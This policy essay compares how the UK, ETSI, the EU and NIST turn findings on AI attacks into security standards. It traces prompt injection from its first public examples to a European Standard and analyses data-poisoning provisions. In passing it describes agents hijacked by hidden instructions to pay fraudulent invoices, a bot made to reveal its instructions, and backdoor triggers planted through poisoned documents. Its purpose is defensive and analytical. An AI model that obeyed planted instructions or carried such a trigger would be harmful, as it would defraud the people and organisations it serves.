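DSIT explained that some respondents had found the testing provisions too prescriptive and that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. Red teaming had only been a recommendation, so the Code didn't lose a requirement. But testers use red teaming to find many of the weaknesses that ordinary checks miss, including vulnerability to the tailored attacks that hijacked an agent in the American study.

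DSIT's decision not to add more specific provisions is harder to defend. When it asked whether the draft gave organisations enough detail, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% didn't know. DSIT called the 45% a majority and cited it in support of the decision. It put the detail instead in a separate document, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT and NCSC officials reviewed. The guide is useful to a company that wants help, but a company can ignore its suggestions and still meet the Code.

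### From the Code to a European Standard

Several respondents wanted DSIT to work through other standards bodies. DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free to download and the process is usually fast. The draft Code already used "shall" and "should" as standards bodies do, so ETSI's committee received a text that looked like a standard. In its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), DSIT promised that the government would update the Code to match whatever ETSI agreed.

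ETSI published the text as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, less than three months after the Code. The specification listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including Google's guide to its own security framework and a 2023 test version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. Read literally, this meant that a small software firm needed a competitor's corporate guide to comply. When the committee prepared the text for the more demanding European Standard procedure, it changed the list to optional reading.

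This change was already in ETSI's September 2025 draft, which went to national standards organisations for a combined public enquiry and vote. The vote ran from 8 September to 8 December. Slovenia's standards body closed its public enquiry on 30 November, probably to leave time to prepare its vote. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it too.

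### How data poisoning became provision 5.2.4-2

The commissioned risk assessment treats data poisoning mainly as a risk in the design phase. If developers don't think through possible attacks, an attacker can insert poisoned data during collection or preparation. An attacker can also corrupt the labels a model learns from, for example by marking fraudulent payments as genuine.

Its closest case study is PoisonGPT. In July 2023, researchers at Mithril Security altered an open language model to give false information, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. They showed that people could download a tampered model without knowing it. But they changed a finished model rather than its training data, and they did it as a demonstration. DSIT was therefore writing a requirement about poisoned web data before it had much evidence of real attacks.

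The worry was reasonable. NCSC's *Thinking about the security of AI systems* points out that developers typically collect vast amounts of training data for language models from the open internet. Nobody can read all of it, and anyone could add to it by publishing a web page.

The wording went through three versions:

1. **Draft Code, May 2024.** Where training data came from public sources, developers and those in charge of the data had to "validate" that it would not compromise their security. A second provision recommended that they keep monitoring those sources for changes.
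2. **Code, January 2025.** Validation gave way to the Code's record-keeping rule: developers shall document the origin and use of public training data, and should log at least each source and the time of collection.
3. **EN 304 223, December 2025.** The wording is the same as in the UK government's Code. The requirement is now provision 5.2.4-2 and the recommendation is 5.2.4-2.1.

The aim changed between the first and second versions from proving that data is clean to being able to trace it afterwards. DSIT recorded the new focus on documentation but didn't explain it. The most likely reason is that no developer could have complied with the draft, because nobody can reliably validate billions of web pages. Dropping the advice to monitor sources is harder to justify, since a developer can at least watch the sites it uses most.

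Suppose a developer's software copies a page from a public encyclopedia at 2 p.m. on 3 March. Vandals had planted false text there ten minutes earlier, and an editor removes it at 2.30. In June, a researcher reports the attack. If the developer logged the page's address and the time, it can find out in minutes that it copied the poisoned version. If it recorded only "public web pages, spring 2026, used for general training", it can't find this out, even though it has arguably met the requirement. Most of the security value is in the recommendation to log the address and time, which a company can skip.

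Even a perfect log only helps with poisoning that somebody else has discovered, and the provision doesn't require the developer to retrain the model. Other parts of the standard help a little. Developers shall check and clean data where they have access to it, their threat analysis should cover poisoning, and operators should check their logs for signs of it.

New evidence arrived while the national bodies were voting. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the technology minister, mentioned a large study of data poisoning by the AI Security Institute. In October 2025 the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden trigger in a language model. The number was roughly the same across the model sizes they tested, up to 13 billion parameters. Many people had assumed that an attacker would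 need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

The finding strengthens the case for logging individual pages, because a vague record could easily miss 250 documents. A committee persuaded by it might have changed the "should" in 5.2.4-2.1 to "shall". But a proposal made during the final vote comes very late. ETSI's *NSOs Guide* provides for a second national vote, which would have delayed the whole standard over one provision. The consultation 16 months earlier was the better opportunity, because DSIT was still rewriting the text.

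### Thirteen principles in five phases

EN 304 223 covers an AI system from the decision to build it to its disposal. Most of its principles assign main responsibility to the developer, the operator who puts the system to use, or the data custodian who controls the data. One organisation can have several roles. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is an operator, and if it adapts the model using its own scans, it becomes a developer too.

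| Phase | Principles | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Give the system only the permissions it needs |
| Secure development | 5. Identify and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | Keep an inventory of assets and how they connect |
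| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Tell users where and how their data will be used |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | Log what the system and its users do |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Delete the relevant data and settings when retiring a model |

When ETSI (2025) launched the specification, it counted 72 provisions under these principles, and the European Standard has the same number. Of these, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 only make recommendations. The recommendations cluster in testing and monitoring (Principles 9 and 12), where only three of the ten provisions contain a requirement. For example, an operator must log what its system does, but analysing the logs for signs of an attack is only recommended.

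Some of the requirements are too general to audit, such as the one that systems shall be designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". The standard doesn't specify which attacks, how strong they may be or how often the system may fail, so a strict auditor could fail every language model on the market and a lenient one could pass any company that had thought about the problem.

The introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it or AI agents. The standard recommends that designers make human oversight possible, but it doesn't require human approval of new payees, which would stop the invoice theft.

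General wording can cover newer systems and is easier for dozens of organisations to agree on. The provision on permissions applies to agents even though it was probably written with simpler systems in mind, and a precise rule about the chatbots of 2024 would already look dated. But someone eventually has to turn general wording into tests. The standard refers readers to a companion document on checking compliance, TS 104 216, and in June 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government was still working with ETSI to produce it. Companies therefore went at least six months with a standard but no agreed way to show that they met it.

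### How the three routes differ

ETSI is one of three European standards organisations. The others are CEN, which covers most industries, and CENELEC, which covers electrical technology. CEN and CENELEC run many committees jointly, including the one on AI. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, do the same at the global level.

| | ETSI | CEN and CENELEC | ISO and IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can propose** | Four or more members, such as companies, universities and government departments | National standards bodies, committees, the European Commission | National standards bodies, committees, some partner organisations |
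| **Who drafts** | Members' own staff | Experts whom national bodies appoint | Experts whom national bodies appoint |
| **Who votes** | The committee on a specification; national bodies on a European Standard | National bodies, with more weight for larger countries | National bodies, with one vote per country |
| **Main stages** | Draft, committee approval; for a European Standard, a combined enquiry and vote of about three months | Proposal, draft, enquiry (about 12 weeks), formal vote (about 8 weeks) | Proposal, working draft, committee draft, enquiry (12 weeks), final vote (8 weeks) |
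| **Usual duration** | Often a year or less for a specification, longer for a European Standard | About three years | About 18 months to three years |

The figures are typical, but individual projects vary a lot. Drafting takes most of the time, since the votes last only a few months. ISO and IEC committees may also skip the committee draft stage, and a text that passes its enquiry without serious objections may not need a final vote.

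For a government department, the biggest difference between ETSI and ISO is how many people it has to persuade before work can start. If DSIT wants ETSI to write a specification on agent hijacking, it needs support from three other members, perhaps a telephone company, a university and a security firm, and can then send its own official to draft the text. At ISO, the same official would first have to convince a BSI committee, which could stop the proposal before any other country saw it. If the committee agreed, BSI would submit the proposal. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote would then have to approve it, and several would have to promise experts.

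Going through ISO takes longer, but an ISO standard can reach countries where a document from ETSI, a European telecommunications body, carries little weight. Many large companies also already follow ISO's security standards. DSIT got its text through ETSI quickly partly because it could skip much of the persuasion that the ISO route requires. Some of that persuasion is still needed, because organisations outside Europe have yet to decide whether to use EN 304 223.

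### The AI Act route

A company can't use ETSI's EN 304 223 to gain the legal benefit of a harmonised standard. Estonia's national catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation in its entry for the standard. The EU has a separate project to provide that benefit, which starts from the law instead of a government's code.

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit. It requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

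Because the law names the attacks, a drafting committee can't easily leave them out, but the list reflects the concerns of the time it was written. The Commission published the first version in April 2021, more than a year before prompt injection had a name. A committee can still treat a hidden instruction as an input designed to make a model err, but that description fits awkwardly when a hijacked agent correctly follows the instruction and pays a criminal's invoice.

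The Commission consults a committee of member states before it requests harmonised standards. According to ETSI (2024), national standards bodies then accept or reject the request. The Commission sent its request for the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, while the law was still being negotiated. It asked for standards on ten subjects, including cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025.

The committee missed that deadline. In October 2025, the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the work, such as publishing a standard straight after a successful enquiry, without a formal vote. The cybersecurity standard (draft prEN 18282) was still unfinished at the end of the year, eight months after the original deadline. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, due to apply from August 2026, partly because the standards weren't ready. Under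 the proposal, some rules could be delayed until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

ETSI finished EN 304 223 first, although its committee started later. The comparison is a little unfair to CEN and CENELEC, because ETSI began with a text that DSIT had already consulted on. ETSI could also leave "withstand adversarial AI attacks" undefined, since nobody's right to sell a product depended on meeting the standard. A harmonised standard must be precise enough for a company to prove it has met Article 15, and the Commission can refuse to cite one that falls short. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" instead.

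ISO and the IEC have a closely related project, ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems. It reached the enquiry stage in 2025. It describes attacks such as poisoning and evasion and gives organisations guidance on how to detect and reduce them. Companies could use it worldwide, and European drafters can borrow from it. But it recommends measures without requiring them, so a company couldn't prove compliance with Article 15 just by following it.

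### Do companies dominate the committees?

Drafting a standard takes a lot of unpaid time. If a committee holds a two-hour call every week and each member spends another four hours reading drafts and writing comments, that is 810 hours per member over three years of 45 working weeks each, or about 100 working days. A large technology company can give the job to a full-time standards specialist, but a charity, a small security firm or a university laboratory usually can't. Critics therefore argue that companies end up writing the standards that are supposed to restrain them.

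In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that more than half the members of the CEN and CENELEC committee on AI came from companies or consultancies. The European Commission complained in its 2022 standardisation strategy that some multinationals had more votes than bodies representing entire groups of stakeholders. This concern applied particularly to ETSI, where companies join directly and larger ones can have more votes when a committee fails to reach consensus.

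However, counting members doesn't show who wins the arguments. Companies also know things that a committee needs, such as whether anyone can validate a web-sized dataset. In the British case, techUK's doubts didn't stop the Code, and ETSI left the wording of the provision on poisoned data unchanged. If companies weakened that provision, they did so earlier, during the government's consultation.

That consultation is difficult to judge from outside because DSIT attributed most changes to unnamed "stakeholders". Organisations sent 68% of the responses, and among those that gave a location, 54% were in the UK and 26% in North America. But a reader can't tell whether the objections to red teaming came from developers who wanted to avoid the cost or from testers who thought the wording was poor. DSIT could have made this clear by publishing the comments on each provision with the commenters' names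 and its replies. Standards committees keep tables of this kind, but outsiders can rarely see them.

Since 2023, the EU has tried to limit companies' power by letting only national standards bodies take the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. In ETSI's procedure for such standards, these bodies collect public comments during a 90-day enquiry and cast all the votes. Individual companies no longer make the final decision, but they still do most of the drafting. They can also join the national committees that decide how each country votes, and a multinational can try to join one in every country where it has an office.

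Some organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses receive EU funding to take part. They can comment on drafts during the enquiry but can't vote. Individual experts can apply for grants through StandICT, an EU-funded programme that supports work on digital standards. This funding eases the shortage of time, but a newcomer may still need months to learn the rules that a company's specialist already knows.

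Open consultation costs participants less. CEN (2025) reported that 31 national bodies, or 91%, had websites where people could comment on drafts. But most public enquiries come late, when the committee has settled the structure and is reluctant to rewrite it. ETSI improved on this for standards under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, by putting unfinished drafts online for comment much earlier than usual. But ETSI (2026) warned that it might hold comments that arrived after 16 April for a future revision.

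Governments could also pay the researchers who discover attacks on AI systems to help write the requirements. An AI Security Institute researcher who had worked on the poisoning study could have explained to ETSI's committee why 250 documents matter and what a useful log would contain. The funding would have to last until publication, because committees often decide which comments to accept in the final months. An expert whose grant ends after the first draft won't be there to object if someone proposes changing "shall" to "should", which turns a requirement into a recommendation.

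## Turning threat findings into national guidance: the work of NIST

A government can also write detailed security guidance itself instead of waiting for a committee to agree on a standard. In the United States, NIST does much of this work. Federal agencies must use SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, and many companies use it too, by choice or because a government contract requires it.

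NIST is turning what it knows about attacks on AI into three kinds of document:

- **A taxonomy** defines the attacks and gives each one an identifier, so that everyone means the same thing by "indirect prompt injection".
- **A profile** lists the outcomes an organisation should achieve, such as being able to tell which AI system took which action.
- **Overlays** adapt individual SP 800-53 controls to AI systems, in enough detail for a security team to apply and an auditor to check.

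Only the taxonomy has a finished edition so far, and that dates from March 2025.

### The attack taxonomy

Researchers often classify attacks differently. Dehghantanha (2026), for example, sorted attacks on agents into injected prompts, poisoned knowledge bases, exploits of tools and plug-ins, and threats that emerge when several agents interact. If an attacker plants a document with a hidden instruction in a company's knowledge base, one analyst could log the attack as an injected prompt and another as poisoning. A committee that received both reports might mistake them for two separate problems.

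*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft taxonomy NIST released on 9 November, is meant to give other standards and practice guides a common language. The draft (SP 2400-102) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A criminal who emails a false invoice to a payment agent attacks a system already in use, needs only an email account, and may know nothing about the model. Someone who poisons a public dataset acts before training and needs a way to edit a web page. These details help a defender choose a control because they show what the attacker needs.

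NIST says the draft draws on a literature review, conversations with experts and research by its own specialists. That list does not include incident reports, so the taxonomy may be slow to add an attack that criminals invent before researchers do, unless one of the experts has seen it. One of the five authors is Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute, so British test results can informally influence the American document.

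The previous edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dealt mainly with predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text or images. It covered indirect prompt injection but discussed agents only briefly. The new draft focuses on agents and indexes attacks on them separately. The index lets someone writing a control cite the exact attack that the control should stop. Anyone can comment on the draft until 18 December, so the entries may still change.

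### The Cyber AI Profile

Once an attack has been identified, companies still need to know what to do about it. NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework lists desirable outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies these outcomes to AI. The preliminary draft, IR 8596, came out in December 2025 and has three focus areas: protecting AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for cyber defence ("Defend") and resisting AI-enabled attacks ("Thwart").

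The draft sets the three areas side by side for every outcome. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides for a meeting in April, shows how this works for outcome PR.AA-01, which is about managing identities and credentials:

| Focus area | Sample advice | Draft priority |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Give AI systems their own identities, so that people can trace what each system did | 1 (high) |
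| Defend | Use AI to flag unusual logins, and give defensive agents traceable identities | 2 (moderate) |
| Thwart | "Standard cybersecurity practices apply", since AI will make it easier for attackers to obtain credentials | 1 (high) |

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft Cyber AI Profile and held a workshop on it in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants said the profile needed consistent terms and asked how it could stay stable over time. They also wanted practical help, such as example use cases. In response to the comments, NIST held three online sessions in the spring. The 28 April session covered the priority numbers and the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

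#### Should the profile rank anything?

Commenters found the priority levels unclear. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for the April session, offered four options: define the three levels better, add a fourth, replace them with a scale of how far AI changes ordinary practice, or drop priorities. NIST preferred the last option. It argued that a hospital and a shop have different priorities, that rankings could clash with those in other NIST profiles, and that AI changes too fast for any ranking to last. A low ranking could also make it harder for a security team to get money for something its organisation badly needs.

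These are good arguments against one fixed ranking for everybody, but dropping priorities would make the profile less useful for passing on horizon-scanning results. An agency might spend months establishing that agent hijacking has become more urgent than model theft, and the profile would have no obvious place to record it. The preliminary draft had promised "prioritized cybersecurity guidelines". Without them, each organisation has to assess the threats itself, which a bank can do but a small charity probably can't. The scale showing how far AI changes ordinary practice would at least have shown such readers where their existing security was least likely to be enough.

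#### When ordinary security is enough

NIST uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" for outcomes where it found nothing specific to AI. Encrypting a stored model, for instance, is no different from encrypting other stored data. But commenters pointed out that organisations disagree about what is standard, and that the phrase could hide real differences. The "Thwart" row above uses the phrase for an outcome with the highest priority, so readers get no new instructions for it.

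NIST preferred the definition "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". This is more accurate because it reports the result of a search without assuming that everyone has the same standard practices. However, it still implies that readers' existing security programme is sufficient. A rejected alternative would have reminded them to apply ordinary safeguards to an AI system's integrations and "action channels" (the means by which it acts in the world), which would have been useful to anyone running an agent.

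NIST devoted the session on 5 May to agents and zero trust, an approach that checks every access request, even from inside the network. A session on 12 May discussed delivery formats. None of this has yet produced a new draft. In November the project's web page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". The April roadmap lists a full public draft, another workshop and possibly a second draft before the final version.

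### Five overlays and one outline

The profile calls for organisations to give their agents traceable identities but does not specify the technical details. Participants at NIST's first workshop on the profile, in April 2025, asked for guidance they could implement, and NIST proposed the overlays that August.

SP 800-53 contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen a control), most of them written for any computer system. An overlay is a selection of those that matter for a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can also modify controls, add guidance, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves to each organisation, such as how often to scan for flaws.

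NIST plans overlays for five use cases, in four volumes. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's page, listed only one piece of overlay text when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026:

| Use case | Planned volume | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | A | Annotated outline from January 2026 |
| Adapting and using generative AI | B | Proposal |
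| Security controls for AI developers | C | Proposal |
| Using a single AI agent | D | Proposal |
| Using several agents together | D | Proposal |

The project is late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, NIST (2026) moved the target for the methodology and Volume A to the third quarter, which ended in June, but still planned to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources". The October page lists neither document.

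#### What the outline contains

According to the January outline, NIST starts with the attacks in the 2025 taxonomy and matches them to SP 800-53 controls. It assumes that the organisation already applies the catalogue's "moderate" baseline, a standard set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. It then tailors the controls to the use case. Each entry has a field for the identifier of the relevant attack, which would let an auditor trace a control to the threat that justified it.

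The outline includes 11 sample controls and lists another 48 as candidates. One candidate would have organisations use intelligence from all available sources when they assess risk, which would give a company's security team a formal reason to read government agencies' published warnings.

Ten of the 11 samples only add to a control's explanatory discussion. The other, on vulnerability scanning, also sets a value that the catalogue leaves open. None changes what a control requires. NIST chose the samples as illustrations, so the finished overlay may be stricter. But explanation alone, like a "should" in a standard, doesn't oblige anyone to act. NIST expects the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software. This is reasonable for a model that predicts when a machine will break down, but harder to defend for an agent that reads emails from strangers and spends money.

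NIST has also left controls for agents until last, although its own taxonomy now concentrates on them. It probably began with predictive AI because researchers have studied attacks on it for longer, which makes it a good subject for testing a new method. As a result, organisations that already use agents will have to wait the longest for controls written for these systems.

### Following one attack through the documents

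Suppose a federal agency uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and a security officer wants NIST's help to prevent the false-invoice theft, in which a hidden instruction redirects a payment. The officer would start with the taxonomy, whose 2025 edition describes the attack as indirect prompt injection. The new draft's index of attacks on agents should help the officer find related ones.

The officer would find advice in the profile to give the agent its own identity. This wouldn't stop a theft, but investigators could then see that the agent made the payment, not a clerk using the same account. That would help them report the incident correctly, and it would fit well with the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, which cite the Cybersecurity Framework throughout.

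The officer would next look for the overlay on agents, which doesn't exist. The closest available text is the entry on least privilege (AC-06) in the outline for predictive AI, which advises organisations to authorise only the minimum access that users, services and models need. As with the UK Code, this doesn't help when the agent's job is to make payments. The outline also lists a candidate control that restricts inputs to trusted sources (SI-10(05)), but has no tailored text for it. The control could block an invoice from a stranger, but not one that the criminal sends from a real supplier's hacked email account.

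SP 800-53 already contains a more promising safeguard. An enhancement called dual authorization, AC-03(02), requires two authorised people to approve whatever actions an organisation chooses. An overlay could name "the first payment to any new account" as the action. It would also have to specify whether the agent counts as one of the two, since the enhancement was written with people in mind. The agency would need two clerks to approve the payment if the agent doesn't count, but only one if it does. The enhancement isn't in the moderate baseline or on the outline's list, so the officer would have to know about it already.

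The links between the documents also need work. The outline uses identifiers from the 2025 taxonomy, so NIST will have to check its matches against the new edition before it writes the volume on agents. The similar codes in the documents could also confuse readers. AML.M0005, in the profile's sample row, is a safeguard in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, while AML.011, in the outline, is an example of a NIST attack identifier. The January participants wanted consistent terms, which would help avoid this kind of confusion.

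### From NIST to international committees

NIST coordinates the federal government's work on AI standards, but American policy leaves formal standards to bodies led by the private sector. INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector, represents the United States on SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for general AI standards, as NIST explains in an outline for a proposed standard.

Since March 2025, NIST has been piloting a way to give these committees a better start. Under the Zero Drafts project, it writes a detailed draft before formal work begins. According to NIST, the steps are as follows:

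1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which to choose and what to cover.
2. It publishes a concept paper or outline for each topic it selects.
3. It writes a full draft and revises it in response to comments.
4. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard.

People who don't have time for years of committee meetings can comment at the early stages, and the committee has a draft to start from. The members can still rewrite that draft, and NIST expects they probably will.

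The pilot covers two of the four topics that NIST originally offered: public documentation of models and datasets, and a general framework for testing and evaluating AI. It leaves out AI concepts and terminology, and ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content such as deepfakes. None of the four is about attacks on AI systems. NIST looks for subjects that are well defined and "mature enough for standardization", and a newly discovered attack will seldom qualify. A zero draft on agent hijacking might also have to go through a different American committee, because the ISO and IEC subcommittee on information security, SC 27, handles their work on security threats to AI.

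The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), appeared in July 2026, about 16 months after the project began. NIST took comments until 16 September and said that the next revision might be the last before submission. By comparison, 19 months passed between the British government's draft Code and ETSI's adoption of the European Standard based on it. The comparison favours Britain, which could build on the NCSC's existing guidelines, while NIST also had to choose its topics. A zero draft saves time only if it shortens the committee's work by more than the time NIST spent writing it. Dunietz, who heads NIST's AI standards group, treated whether zero drafts will do this as an open question in the presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts*.

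### Speed, coherence and consent

NIST can publish guidance without a vote, which should make it faster than a standards body, and for some documents it is. NIST produced a new draft of the taxonomy 20 months after the last edition and gave the public 39 days to comment, compared with 12 weeks for a typical ISO enquiry. The profile and overlays have been much slower. NIST published the concept paper for the profile in February 2025 and had not released a full public draft by November 2026. ETSI took less time than that to turn the British draft into an adopted standard.

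The type of document probably explains much of the difference. A taxonomy doesn't oblige anyone to buy or change anything, so people have less reason to object to it. A control costs money to implement, and NIST has to make it suit organisations as different as a tax office and a hospital, whether or not the process ends in a vote. Staffing and funding also matter, as NIST acknowledged in its overlay timetable.

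As a single agency, NIST can make its documents fit together more easily than Europe can, where separate committees are responsible for EN 304 223 and the AI Act's cybersecurity standard. If NIST finishes the series, a federal auditor will be able to start with an attack, find the control that addresses it, and check that control with the assessment procedures that already accompany SP 800-53. As the invoice example shows, this advantage is still mostly a plan.

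NIST can revise its guidance without a vote, which is useful when attacks keep changing, and in June it used a mathematical proof to argue for continual updating. But the same freedom exposes the guidance to politics. Within three weeks of the President's order on "Super Intelligence", NIST had renamed the overlay project, and the Cyber AI Profile is now the Cyber SI Profile. No single government could rename an ISO standard this way. The renaming left the technical content unchanged, but an ISO committee that wants to borrow from future NIST texts will have to translate the terms back.

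NIST's consultations are open, and the comments on the profile and the zero drafts are subject to public release, so outsiders can usually see more of NIST's work than of a standards committee's. But NIST decides which of the 1,400 comments to accept, and a company or foreign government that disagrees can't vote against the result. In a formal standards body, enough objections can stop a text, so its supporters have to persuade other members before publishing it. That takes time and often weakens the wording, but members who voted for a requirement can't as easily dismiss it later as another country's policy.

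This kind of consent matters little for the taxonomy, because a committee abroad can use a good definition without anyone's permission, but it matters much more for a rule requiring a person to approve an agent's payments. NIST could bring such a rule into American federal offices through an overlay, but a supplier in Germany or Japan would have little reason to follow it unless a customer asked for it or its own standards body had agreed to it.

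## Reducing the delay and keeping standards current

Gathering evidence and winning other members' consent both take time, and an agency that wants to shorten the delay needs to know which causes more of it. Prompt injection is a good case for measuring this because almost every step from discovery to standard is recorded in a dated document.

### From a tweet to a European Standard

In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which a line of text made GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, abandon a translation task. Willison (2022) named the attack on 12 September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. By 15 September, according to The Decoder, people had hijacked a Twitter bot meant to be cheerful about remote work and got it to reveal its instructions. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, still lists the episode as *Prompt injection attacks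 against GPT-3* (2022).

The indirect form took another five months. *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation* (Koltermann, 2023) recounts that two people from a German IT company took the idea to researchers at CISPA, a German cybersecurity institute, in mid-February 2023. The group tested the idea and wrote up the first results within a week. They later confirmed that the attack worked on real products and told OpenAI and Microsoft, which could not fully fix the problem.

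Governments noticed prompt injection quickly. On 14 March, *ChatGPT and large language models*, by David C and Paul J, two technical directors at Britain's NCSC, mentioned in half a sentence that the models were prone to "injection attacks". The first real guidance seems to have come from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, initials it shares with the British Standards Institution). Its *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* (2023), published on 3 May, described instructions hidden in web pages and documents. Its warning *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), published on 18 July, listed countermeasures.

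| Step | Date | Weeks since previous step | Mostly spent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public examples | 12 September 2022 | – | – |
| Paper on the indirect form | 23 February 2023 | 23 | Evidence |
| First government guidance | 3 May 2023 | 10 | Evidence |
| Government warning with countermeasures | 18 July 2023 | 11 | Evidence |
| Entry in NIST's taxonomy | January 2024 | 24 | Both |
| ETSI Technical Specification | 15 April 2025 | 67 | Procedure |
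| European Standard | 8 December 2025 | 34 | Procedure |

The whole process took 169 weeks, or about three years and three months. Evidence accounts for 44 of those weeks and procedure for 101, about 60% of the total. Some of the early delay was probably unavoidable, because few chatbots could read web pages in 2022. The German office also used its time to reproduce some of the published attacks. By contrast, the British government spent most of the 67 weeks before the specification on studies, consultation and redrafting. That work also covered 12 other principles, so not all of it should be attributed to prompt injection.

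The table also flatters the standard. ETSI's two documents mention indirect prompt injection only in their introductions, so the dates show when the term appeared, not when a requirement did. Comparing the German advice with the standard gives a better idea of what companies now have to do:

| German advice, July 2023 | European Standard, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Assess the risk from indirect prompt injection | Requires a threat analysis, but names other attacks as examples |
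| Limit the model's actions to the minimum needed | Requires this for permissions on other systems |
| Have a person authorise critical actions | Recommends only that human oversight be possible |
| Make actions reversible or run them in isolation | No equivalent |
| Test the system by attacking it | Requires security testing and recommends independent testers |

For human authorisation, then, the delay hasn't ended. The European Standard came out nearly 29 months after the German warning and doesn't require it.

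### Post-quantum cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography is new encryption meant to resist quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the most widely used kinds of public-key encryption. NIST invited researchers to submit replacements in December 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024.

NIST's procedure took nearly eight years, about four times as long as the procedural steps for prompt injection. It still finished before anyone was known to have a quantum computer that could carry out the attack. The long procedure carried some risk, because spies can collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, but it gave researchers time to find insecure candidates. One, SIKE, survived more than four years of public scrutiny before two mathematicians broke it in 2022 with an ordinary computer. If NIST had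 rushed, it might have put SIKE in a standard.

Shor's result was also unusually precise about which mathematical problems would stop being hard, so cryptographers could build replacements on other problems. Nobody has a comparable replacement for a language model that confuses instructions with data. Attackers also didn't have to wait for a quantum computer, since anyone with a Twitter account could hijack the remote-work bot within days of the first examples.

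AI agencies could run a competition like NIST's, though they can't follow its timetable. NIST published every candidate so that specialists worldwide could attack it. A similar contest for prompt injection defences would show which ones survive months of adaptive attacks.

### What NIST's proof establishes

If no defence lasts, standards have to change continually. NIST has supported this conclusion with a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev, who released a preprint in December 2025 and published the final article in *IEEE Security & Privacy* on 14 May 2026. On 9 June, NIST publicised the proof as showing that there will always be a prompt that defeats an AI system's guardrails, but the theorem is narrower than that claim.

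The proof begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy blocks some of those prompts. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because someone can always lengthen a harmful one by adding a harmless sentence in front. Vassilev treats the guardrails as a "checker", a procedure that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. The argument then runs as follows:

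1. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for some prompt. A programmer could then write a search program that goes through all blocked prompts and all proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
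4. The search program needs only some fixed code and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. That is about 20 bits if *n* is a million. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
5. A short program would then output a prompt that no short program can output, which is a contradiction.

No checker can verify every true statement about prompts. This is a form of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

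But the unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to produce a prompt, and a filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing that length. The policy also already blocks the prompts used in the proof. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any policy. That may well be true of useful systems, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because a single rule that rejects every prompt is a finite policy that no prompt can evade. A proof of the broader claim would have to require the system to keep answering harmless prompts.

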